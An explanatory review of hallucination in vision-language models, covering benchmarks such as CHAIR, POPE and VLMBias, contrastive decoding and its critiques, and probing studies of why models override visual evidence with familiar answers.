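# Hallucination and the Lack of Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models

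## How a vision-language model answers, and three ways it goes wrong

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and there are many smaller ones that anyone can download. People give them photographs, charts and scanned forms, and ask for a description or an answer to a question. Sometimes the reply mentions things that the picture does not show, in the same fluent prose as a correct reply. Researchers call this hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) measured it in the automatic captions of its time. Two other failures often occur with it. A model can answer from habit, without using the relevant part of the image, and it can fail to correct an error when a user asks it to check.

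An example photograph shows a kitchen table with a black keyboard in the middle and a white mug to its left. Behind them is a packet of biscuits labelled "contains nuts". There is no computer mouse.

### From photograph to reply

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the three parts that most vision-language models have. An image encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches and the question as one sequence.

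A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, so the converted patches are called visual tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 turns a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which could contain a few words of small print on the biscuit packet.

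Some current models, including Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder and feed the patches almost directly to the language model. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models with and without a pretrained encoder. With the encoder, a model got 90% of the digits in answers about documents right with the real page, and 62% when a uniform grey image replaced it. Without the encoder, the real page added only 2 to 3 points over the grey image. The encoder mainly supplied layout, the arrangement of the patches, which is needed to read the letters of a label in order. Large encoder-free models do learn layout, since their scores on document images overlap with those of recent models that have an encoder.

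The reply comes one token at a time. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written so far. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation with the longer text. Suppose the reply has reached "On the table are a keyboard and a". Both "mug" and "mouse" are now likely. No step in this procedure compares the chosen word with the photograph. The photograph matters only in so far as it has shifted the probabilities.

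### Where an error can enter

An image can lose detail before the language model starts, and on the kitchen table the label is the detail most likely to be lost. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra shrinks a 2048 by 2048 pixel image to 1600 by 1600 at the "high" setting, though the default setting keeps the full size. Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists a similar reduction for recent Claude models, from 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449. The projector can lose more detail. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared which images had the most similar vectors before and after projection, and found that these sets of neighbours diverged by 40 to 60%. Areas that lost a lot of information also predicted which questions models struggled with.

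A detail can also survive and still fail to affect the answer, because the language model has a strong expectation from its training text, called a language prior. *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) points out that keyboards and mice appear together so often that the presence of a keyboard may push a model towards "mouse" or "monitor". In *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5 wrote "seven" when shown Snow White with six dwarfs, and gave the same answer without the picture.

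Ren and colleagues also tried to show that the image encoder does not cause the errors. They took photographs for which LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly answered whether an object was present, and tested the encoder alone on them. It was right in 83% of cases, but the precision and recall they report (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of those photographs, so always answering "present" would have done almost as well. Their other test, which compared the model's token probabilities with and without the image, is better evidence. The probabilities differed much less where the model hallucinated than where it did not (a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions, of 0.46 against 1.20), so the wrong answers were closer to what the text alone would have produced.

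In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. On 83 examples, simple classifiers attached to the encoders of six open models could tell blurred from clean pictures 72 to 79% of the time, yet the models' top answers changed only 2 to 11% of the time. Zhang chose these examples because one of the six models had hardly reacted to the blur, so the result is partly circular for that model, but the other five behaved similarly. An encoder may also register that a region is blurry without having registered what was there.

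Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested this more directly by looking for the correct answer itself inside the model. They paired ordinary pictures with edited versions in which the correct count had changed, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but gave the old number for 131 of the edited versions of those pictures. In about half the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a classifier applied to one of its intermediate layers still assigned the true count a probability above 50%. So the information often got past the encoder but didn't affect the reply.

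Priors do not explain every error, however. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) analysed 10,791 answers from three small open models to questions about colours, materials and states, where the correct answer was always no. Each question was also asked with a blank grey image. How strongly a model leaned towards yes on the blank image barely predicted its errors on the real one (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.18). The paper also reports a "visual signal" that correlated with errors at 0.76 to 0.84, but a high correlation was to be expected, because this signal is the model's preference for yes over no on the real image, which amounts to its answer. The weak correlation for the blank image is the more important finding, although colour words with a stronger prior did attract more false yeses, while material words did not.

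A model also uses the text it has already written as input, so mentioning a mouse in the first sentence makes a mouse mat more likely in the second. *IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that in eight open models, false objects came later in a caption than real ones, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of its length. The paper also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. The image's share of attention fell by between 26 and 80% from the start of a reply to its end, partly because the weights add up to one and every new word takes a little from the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) builds on the hypothesis that removing the first false object makes later ones rarer. The later position of false objects doesn't by itself prove this hypothesis, since a caption may simply begin with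 the large, obvious objects and leave the difficult ones for the end.

Most of these experiments needed access to a model's internal states, and they used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. It is unknown how far the proportions apply to the largest commercial models.

### Hallucination, shallow reasoning and lack of self-correction

A hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support, regardless of what produced the statement. For example, "A mouse lies to the right of the keyboard" is a hallucination if the image shows no mouse there.

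In shallow reasoning, a model answers from a familiar pattern or a cue in the question without examining the relevant part of the image. The answer lacks grounding, which is the dependence of an answer on what the image shows. It may be a hallucination, as when the model says the table holds a mouse because keyboards usually come with mice. It may also be correct. Asked whether the table holds a mug, the same model could say "yes" because kitchen tables often do, and nobody reading that answer could tell that it did not depend on the mug in the photograph. A model can also hallucinate while using the image, for example by mistaking the mug's shadow for a mouse.

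Correct answers of this kind may be common. Zhou and colleagues blurred test pictures step by step until no outline was recognisable. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. An unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence survives the blur, as the researchers admit, but it is hard to believe that enough survives the strongest blur for about half of the questions.

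Self-correction means that a model revises its own answer without an outside source telling it what is wrong. Suppose the description mentions the mouse and the user writes, "Please check this against the photograph." A model that mentions the mouse again has failed to correct itself, and so has one that keeps the mouse and deletes the mug. If the user writes "There is no mouse" and the model agrees, it has accepted a correction, which it could do without using the image. Verification is the narrower task of judging whether a given answer is right. A model might correctly reject the sentence about the mouse and then replace the mouse with a trackpad.

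### What the false statement is about

Researchers sort hallucinations by their content, but their lists differ. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) sorts them into errors about objects, attributes and relations, and puts wrong quantities under attributes. Rani, Rawte and colleagues (2024) list eight types, including wrong counts, misread text, wrong places and wrong identities. Five types are enough for the kitchen table example.

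| Type | The error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A thing that is absent | "There is a mouse beside the keyboard." |
| Attribute | A wrong property of a real thing | "The keyboard is white." |
| Relation | A wrong position or contact | "The mug stands on the keyboard." |
| Count | A wrong number | "There are two mugs." |
| Text | A misreading | "The label reads 'contains no nuts'." |

All of these are errors about the image. A reply could also describe the table perfectly and then add that nobody made keyboards before 1980, which is an error about the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with facts about the world factuality. They also distinguish output that contradicts its source from output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. The white keyboard contradicts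 the photograph. "The owner works from home" may be true, but the photograph does not support it, so it is also a hallucination as a description of the picture.

### Tasks, questions and stakes

In captioning, a model describes an image. In visual question answering, it answers a question about one. Yes-or-no answers are easier to grade than descriptions. If the question is whether there is a mouse on the table and there isn't, "yes" is wrong. A program can check thousands of such answers against a key, although blind guessing will get about half of a balanced set right. An open description has no such key. It may leave out the mug without being false, call the keyboard "computer equipment", or include a detail that no annotator recorded. Scores that compare its wording with human captions can miss an invented object, and Rohrbach and colleagues show a case where such a score ranked a caption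 with an invented bench above a correct one. For free-form answers to questions, Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer, and its judgments matched those of human raters 95.3% of the time. Using this method on a full description would require a reference for everything in the picture.

Some questions have no single right answer. "What is next to the keyboard?" is ambiguous, meaning it has more than one defensible answer for the given image, here the mug or the biscuits. "Who left the keyboard here?" is unanswerable because the photograph does not contain the information, so the model should abstain, that is, reply that the image does not settle the question. "What colour is the mouse?" rests on a false premise but does have a correct answer, which is that there is no mouse. HaloQuest's 7,748 entries include 3,002 false-premise questions and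 1,590 with insufficient context, but the benchmark excludes ambiguous questions so that every question has a clear solution. This makes answers easier to score, but it also means the benchmark cannot measure how a model handles ambiguity.

How much an error matters depends on the harm a wrong answer could do and on whether the user can check it. A sighted person can catch an invented mouse with a second glance. But a blind user with a nut allergy might ask what the label on the biscuits in the same photograph says. Getting only two words wrong could put that user in hospital, and they asked because they could not read the label themselves. OpenAI describes its models as unsuitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans. Anthropic, in guidance that covers Claude Fable 5.2, asks users to review and verify image interpretations, "especially for high-stakes use cases".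 A blind user cannot do that without another person or another tool.

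## Captions that name objects absent from the picture

Invented objects are easier to count than other hallucinations because people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a dog or a fork. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a measure based on such objects, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Researchers still reported it in late 2026.

### Counting the absent objects in a caption

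To compute CHAIR, a program searches a caption for 80 kinds of object, such as "person", "dog" and "dining table". The list comes from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined every object of these kinds. The program also recognizes synonyms, such as "player" for "person", and a special rule stops it from counting "hot dog" as a dog. An object counts as present if the annotators outlined it or if a human-written caption of the same photograph mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because caption writers leave out many things that the annotators outlined, and because people also write "table" for a coffee table, whereas the annotators outlined only dining tables.

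The measure consists of two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Suppose a chair stands beside the kitchen table, and a model writes "A keyboard, a mouse and a cup on a dining table, with a chair beside it." The caption names five objects from the list and the mouse is absent, so CHAIR$_i$ is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIR$_s$ is 100%. If a caption of another photograph names three objects that are all present, the scores for the pair are 1/8 (12.5%) and 1/2 (50%). The biscuits don't affect the scores because MSCOCO has no category for them, and a model could invent a napkin or a lamp without affecting either score for the same reason.

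CHAIR$_s$ depends heavily on caption length. If each mentioned object had an independent 5% chance of being absent, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an error, but 40% of captions with ten would. A model can also lower both scores by mentioning fewer objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the annotated objects that a caption mentions.

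In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found that between 7.4 and 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the system. Training a system to maximise CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, often made hallucination worse. For one system, the share of captions naming an absent object (CHAIR$_s$) rose from 8.4 to 13.6% while CIDEr improved. Some errors seem to come from language. One system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a plate without a fork. A model that predicted the next word from the caption text alone ranked "fork" first, whereas the top guesses of a classifier that used only the image were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

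### Asking about one object at a time

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to five early vision-language models that could follow instructions. The wording of the instruction had a large effect. Given "Generate a short caption of the image", LLaVA named an absent object in 32.7% of its captions. Given "Provide a brief description of the given image", it did so in 62.7%, and its captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average. The change in wording also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model on CHAIR$_i$.

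Li and colleagues therefore proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Its usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs and six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. There are three sets, which differ only in the absent objects:

- The random set draws them by chance from the list.
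- The popular set takes the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial set takes those that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. For a picture with a keyboard, it might ask about a mouse.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of the questions in the random set correctly, 81.4% in the popular set and 74.4% in the adversarial set. A model that has learned which objects usually appear together will often be right about a mouse beside a keyboard without detecting the mouse. The adversarial questions use pictures where that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

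Captions also tend to name absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture. In photographs with a dining table, 56 to 66% of the objects that four models invented were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables in MSCOCO, although those ten make up only an eighth of the dataset's object list. Some of this is a preference for common objects. Across all photographs, the ten most frequent objects accounted for 42 to 55% of the invented ones, and many of those ten probably accompany dining tables too.

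The early models also had a strong bias towards yes. LLaVA answered yes to more than 95% of the questions in each set. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to practically all of them, so it got half right. POPE's main score, F1, partly hides this bias. It combines precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, with recall, here the share of present objects that get a yes. A model that always answers yes has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67%.

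This weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues worded the question in four ways and found that F1 varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.78 points) than CHAIR$_i$ did under four caption prompts (3.22 points). But they tested LLaVA, whose F1 was bound to stay near 67% as long as it kept answering yes. Their comparison of answers with captions is more convincing. MiniGPT-4 rejected 1,445 objects in its short answers, and only 5 of them appeared in its captions. Agreement in the other direction was weaker, since the model denied 73 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned.

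### Wrong labels and high scores

POPE inherited labeling mistakes from MSCOCO. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all the objects in question. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label. For instance, annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli. Another 13.8% were ambiguous because it was unclear, for example, whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Fewer of the "no" labels were wrong (1.7%) or ambiguous (4.3%).

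Errors were more common among the "no" labels of the adversarial set, where 2.2% were wrong and 7.3% ambiguous, than among those of the random set, where 0.3% were wrong and 1.3% ambiguous. An object that usually accompanies the visible ones is more likely to be present despite the label, perhaps half hidden. Some of the apparent hallucinations on the adversarial set were therefore correct or defensible answers. Most of that set's difficulty is still genuine, because correcting the labels only slightly reduced the number of false "yes" answers. On the random set, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, since they had often made the same mistakes as the annotators.

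The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 open models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The models' average F1 scores were close on the old labels, between 85.7 and 90.1%. On the new labels they scored between 88.2 and 94.2%, and many recognised more than 90% of present objects and rejected more than 90% of absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein conclude that POPE is nearly saturated even with correct labels, and recommend adding tests with harder absent objects.

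*SpecLook* (November 2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image and passes others on for closer inspection. On POPE, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong according to the original labels. The corrected labels make 137 of these right and remove 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors. A difference of one or two points between models means little when three quarters of the recorded errors come from faulty labels.

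Both tests also use the fixed list of objects, so a model loses no points for getting the colour of the keyboard wrong or misreading the label on the biscuits. Neither test counts false statements in a reasoning trace.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

No single test has replaced CHAIR and POPE. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, researchers usually report both alongside tests for the particular task. The captions have become longer, however. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) outlines a common set-up in which the model must describe the image "in detail" in up to 512 tokens.

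In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, named an absent object in 50.0% of its descriptions, compared with 29.4% for InternVL3-8B and 22.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which are both newer. For the two newer models, 7 to 8% of the mentioned objects were absent. These rates are higher than the best ones from 2018, but the 2018 captions were single sentences, so the comparison is weak evidence about progress.

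The largest commercial models of 2026 appear to have no CHAIR scores. Much of the research doesn't use recent open models either. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, from November 2026, tests its method on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023. With the method, 10.0% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentions are absent from the picture, compared with 14.2% for InstructBLIP. Their average F1 scores on POPE are 87.7% and 85.6%, respectively.

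### Length and context

False objects tend to come late in a description, as the measurements in *IKOD* showed. Earlier research attributed this to errors and uncertainty that accumulate as the text grows. Zheng, Qian and colleagues looked for another cause in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025). Using 500 MSCOCO photographs and three open models, they recorded each object word's position as a fraction of the reply's length.

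In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues cropped each photograph to about a third of its area. In another, they put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the reply, and adding more sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still. They explain this by saying that a long description should seem complete without repeating itself, so once the model has named everything it can recognise, it fills the remaining space with objects that would fit the scene.

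The prompt experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The added sentences lengthen the text before each new word, so length alone could also explain the earlier errors. Cropping adds no text, and its result fits better with a model that runs out of things to describe, or that names the obvious ones first.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, compared continuations of the same length. A model continued either a neutral opening or one with more descriptive words but no additional objects. The descriptive opening raised CHAIR$_s$ from 20.0 to 31.7%, so earlier text matters even when length does not change. CHAIR$_i$ rose only from 23.7 to 24.1%, which suggests that the model mentioned more objects after the descriptive opening and was wrong about roughly the same share of them.

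Zheng and colleagues also gave each model five different prompts for the same photograph. On average, only about 30% of the false mentions concerned an object that had come up under just one prompt. The others came back under at least one more. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to find hallucinations by asking again, but it also makes them predictable, and Zheng and colleagues used this in a method called HalTrapper:

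1. **Induce.** The program makes the model continue after it has finished its description. Objects in this forced continuation are likely to be false. Other prompts ask the model to imagine what else the scene might contain.
2. **Detect.** Within one description, the attention patterns of false objects resemble each other more than those of real objects do. The program therefore suspects any object whose pattern resembles those from the forced continuation. It also suspects objects that keep returning in the imagined scenes.
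3. **Suppress.** The program runs the model a second time with the suspects in its context, which makes them more probable there. It uses the difference between the two runs to lower their probability in the actual reply.

Zheng and colleagues report consistent improvements on public benchmarks. They regard this as support for their explanation, but a list of likely false objects would be useful regardless of why the model hallucinates them.

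### Subtracting what the model predicts from a noisy picture

The last step of HalTrapper is a form of contrastive decoding, which changes how a program picks each word and needs no new training. (*Generate, but Verify* (2025) also intervenes while the model is writing, by having it go back and replace doubtful phrases.) Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the best-known version for images. They ran the model on the photograph $v$ and again on a copy $v'$ covered in random noise. With the noisy copy the model has little to go on except its language prior, so words that remain probable there are suspect. The method computes

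$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y \mid v, v', x) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the question, $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction, and a logit is the raw score of a token before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the description of the kitchen table has reached "a keyboard and a", and the logits are 3.0 for "mouse" and 2.8 for "mug". With the noisy copy, "mouse" still gets 2.9, because the word follows from the text, but "mug" falls to 1.0. With $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are 2 × 3.0 − 2.9 = 3.1 for "mouse" and 2 × 2.8 − 1.0 = 4.6 for "mug", so "mug" now leads by 1.5 instead of trailing by 0.2. This works only because the noise lowered "mug" more than "mouse", and the same formula would have favoured "mouse" if the reverse had happened.

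Subtraction can also promote nonsense, since a token that scores low on the real photograph may score even lower on the noisy copy. To prevent this, Leng and colleagues added a plausibility constraint, which excludes every token whose probability, given the real photograph, is less than a fraction $\beta = 0.1$ of that of the most probable token.

On POPE, the method improved accuracy by up to 5.8 points and F1 by up to 7.4 points over direct sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. For LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial MSCOCO questions, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9%. But the precision and recall in the same table imply that the model hallucinated more often with the method, answering yes to 21.5% of the questions about absent objects, compared with 14.8% without it. Its accuracy improved only because it also recognised more of the objects that were present.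 For InstructBLIP, the rate of false yeses fell from about 27% to about 20%.

### Where the gains came from

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination at all, and that its results on POPE have two other causes. One is a shift towards answering yes. On the random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes only 39.2% of the time, although half of the objects were present. It answered yes even less often when given a noisy copy of the image, so subtracting those predictions pushed its answers towards yes. The share of yes answers rose to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial questions from GQA, another collection of photographs, the model already answered yes 54.0% of the time. Contrastive decoding raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

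The other cause is the plausibility constraint. In one of their examples, the model was asked about a mobile phone that was not there, and it gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would produce the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. Because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, the constraint removes "yes", and the answer is always right. Greedy decoding would also always answer "no", without a second run. When Yin and colleagues used sampling with the constraint alone on the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%. On the random questions, the full method scored 1.2 points higher than the constraint alone, but it also answered "yes" more often.

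They then built two sham treatments that could not improve a model's use of the image. One added an instruction to answer yes if possible, and the other changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. On the random MSCOCO questions, the second sham brought LLaVA-1.5-7B to 89.6%, one point more than visual contrastive decoding. This shows that a change of bias alone can raise the benchmark score. Contrastive decoding may also do more than change bias, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

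Bendre and colleagues tested this more directly. They took the questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered yes and checked whether the correction differed when the object was absent. The correction from visual contrastive decoding hardly differed, and it pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards yes. They also extended the criticism to captions, which have no yes-or-no answers to rebalance. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an absent object.

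| How the program picks each word | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding, with the constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The constraint did better without the subtraction than with it, and greedy decoding did best. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the correction with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 51.4%, also better than the real method.

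Chen and colleagues offer a partial defence, though they agree with the critics about the original method, visual contrastive decoding. In their test, a model is given one of 2,000 MSCOCO photographs and five objects, and has to choose the object that is present, so a bias towards yes cannot help. They measured how much each method changes the real object's lead over the absent ones before any constraint applies. This change is 1.7 in the example of the mug and the mouse. For visual contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average change was slightly negative (−0.029), the real object's lead grew in only 41.6% of cases, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%.

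Two later methods, SID and AvisC, did much better. They manipulate the visual tokens inside the model for the second run instead of adding noise to the photograph. SID raised accuracy to 81.5% and AvisC to 83.1%, and AvisC shifted the lead in the right direction for 98.3% of the photographs. SID was less reliable. It corrected 288 wrong answers but changed 81 right ones to wrong, and a stronger correction made it worse.

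Bendre and colleagues found no such benefit from SID for captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B named an absent object in 51.8% of its descriptions with SID and in 50.0% with plain greedy decoding, so the success with five given options did not extend to free description. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues tested AvisC. On POPE, Chen and colleagues found that AvisC raised correct yes answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. A greater tendency to answer yes cannot explain both changes, but a move from sampling to near-greedy decoding could.

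Comparing a new method with greedy decoding would remove that doubt, and some researchers now do this. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its tests of a newer decoding method on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, and reports that the method still has the lowest CHAIR scores. No one has yet run the corresponding test for AvisC on captions from newer models.

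## Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

When a model correctly says that an ordinary dog has four legs, the answer doesn't show whether it used the photograph. Researchers therefore use counterfactual images, which are pictures altered so that the familiar answer is wrong. If the dog in the picture has five legs, a model that relies on what it learned about dogs in training will answer four.

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a test built from 1,392 images, most of them counterfactual. The paper tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

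### How the researchers made the pictures

For the animals, o4-mini suggested 100 well-known species. An image generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers threw out unclear results and kept one picture for each of 91 animals: 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

For the logos, the researchers altered the emblems of five brands, giving Adidas a fourth stripe and Audi a fifth ring, and placed them on athletes' shoes or on cars. They added these surroundings to make the task harder, because some models in a first trial had counted the four Adidas stripes correctly on a plain white background.

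They drew the other five subjects with code: flags, chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. In each grid, the number of dots or tally marks per cell rises from the edge to the centre, but one cell breaks the pattern. The researchers invented the grids, so no model could have known them from training, and the misleading expectation comes from the picture itself.

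The leg-counting prompts, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal," were neutral because they didn't name the species or suggest a number. For the illusions, the task was, for example, to judge whether two lines were equally long.

Before the main test, all five models correctly answered every one of 132 questions about 66 unaltered pictures. So they recognised the subjects and knew the usual numbers. This does not prove that they could count legs, because knowing the usual number was enough. For the illusions, the models only had to name the illusion and give its textbook answer. When they had to compare the lines or circles in the original illusions themselves, they were right 78.02% of the time on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right only 42.68% of the time.

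### Mostly the familiar number

On the test images, mean accuracy was 17.05%. Vo and colleagues also calculated a bias rate:

$$\text{bias rate} = \frac{\text{answers that match the familiar wrong answer}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

They fixed the familiar wrong answer in advance. For a five-legged dog it is four, and for a grid it is the number that would complete the pattern. The bias rate averaged 75.70%.

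| Subject | Alteration | Images | Correct (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 273 | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | Extra stripes, rings, points, curves or prongs | 207 | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26 | 93.45 |
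| Optical illusions | True answer reversed in half of them | 396 | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The image counts include each picture at three sizes, and size made little difference to the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the usual number of legs for every altered animal. If they had tried to count and failed, some of their answers for the five-legged mammals would probably have been three or six.

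The illusion questions make the averages slightly misleading. They have only two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them right and almost every error counts as a familiar answer. Without these questions, mean accuracy drops to 11.4% and the bias rate rises to 80.1%.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on original pictures and 25.11% on altered ones. Some of these questions are debatable. For example, the official answer to whether a four-striped logo is an Adidas logo is no, but a person might reasonably call it a badly drawn one. Another test avoided this problem by showing the models the original animal and the altered one side by side and asking whether both had the same number of legs. The models noticed the difference in only 11.76% of the pairs.

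The background contributed a lot to the errors. When the researchers removed it, or changed it until it no longer resembled the original, accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%. Correct answers therefore replaced only about half of the familiar answers that disappeared. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27% of the total, which suggests that the models also had ordinary trouble counting, partly hidden by the familiar answers.

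### Did the model miss the leg or overrule it?

A model that answers "four" may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or its language prior may have outweighed what it detected. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, was designed to distinguish such causes using only the models' answers. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand. The questions come in control pairs, in which a model answers the same question under two conditions. If the question needs a picture, the model sees the original in one condition and an edited version in the other. If a model could answer from memory, as with a question about geography, one condition has no picture.

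A decision tree then assigns a cause to each failure. Its main rules are:

- If the model is wrong or unsure about the original picture, the cause is "visual illusion". Guan and colleagues use this term for any misreading of an image, whether or not it shows an optical illusion.
- If the model is right about the original and gives the same answer about the edited picture, where it is wrong, the cause is "language hallucination".
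- If the model is right about the original but unsure about the edited picture, or wrong in a way that doesn't repeat its first answer, the cause is again visual illusion.
- If the model has no picture and gives a definite wrong answer, the cause is language hallucination. Saying that it is unsure is acceptable here.

For example, the researchers swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had correctly identified which state lies farther north without a map, and it gave the same answer when shown the altered map. The tree classifies this as language hallucination.

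GPT-4V answered 38.37% of the questions about edited images correctly. It answered only 31.42% of the questions correctly in every version, compared with 15.60% for random answers. The tree classified 46.17% of its failures as visual illusion (misreading the image), 21.86% as language hallucination, and the rest as mixed or uncertain.

But the rule about repeated answers is unreliable. A model that can't detect the edit will also repeat its answer, and so will a model that answers yes to every question. The rule is more reliable for counting questions, because four is only one of many possible wrong answers, but a model that missed a thin fifth leg would also answer "four".

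To find out what a model had detected, Vo and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. They could not probe the five commercial models, so they used LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probe on most of them and tested it on 696 others. Using vectors from the image encoder, the probe told four legs from five with 95.26% accuracy. Its accuracy was 91.24% after the projector and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model. The complete model scored 49.71%, about chance, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the pictures.

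Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it. The probe does show that most of the information reached the last layer, so neither the encoder nor the projector had lost it. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings on pictures like the three-legged ostrich.

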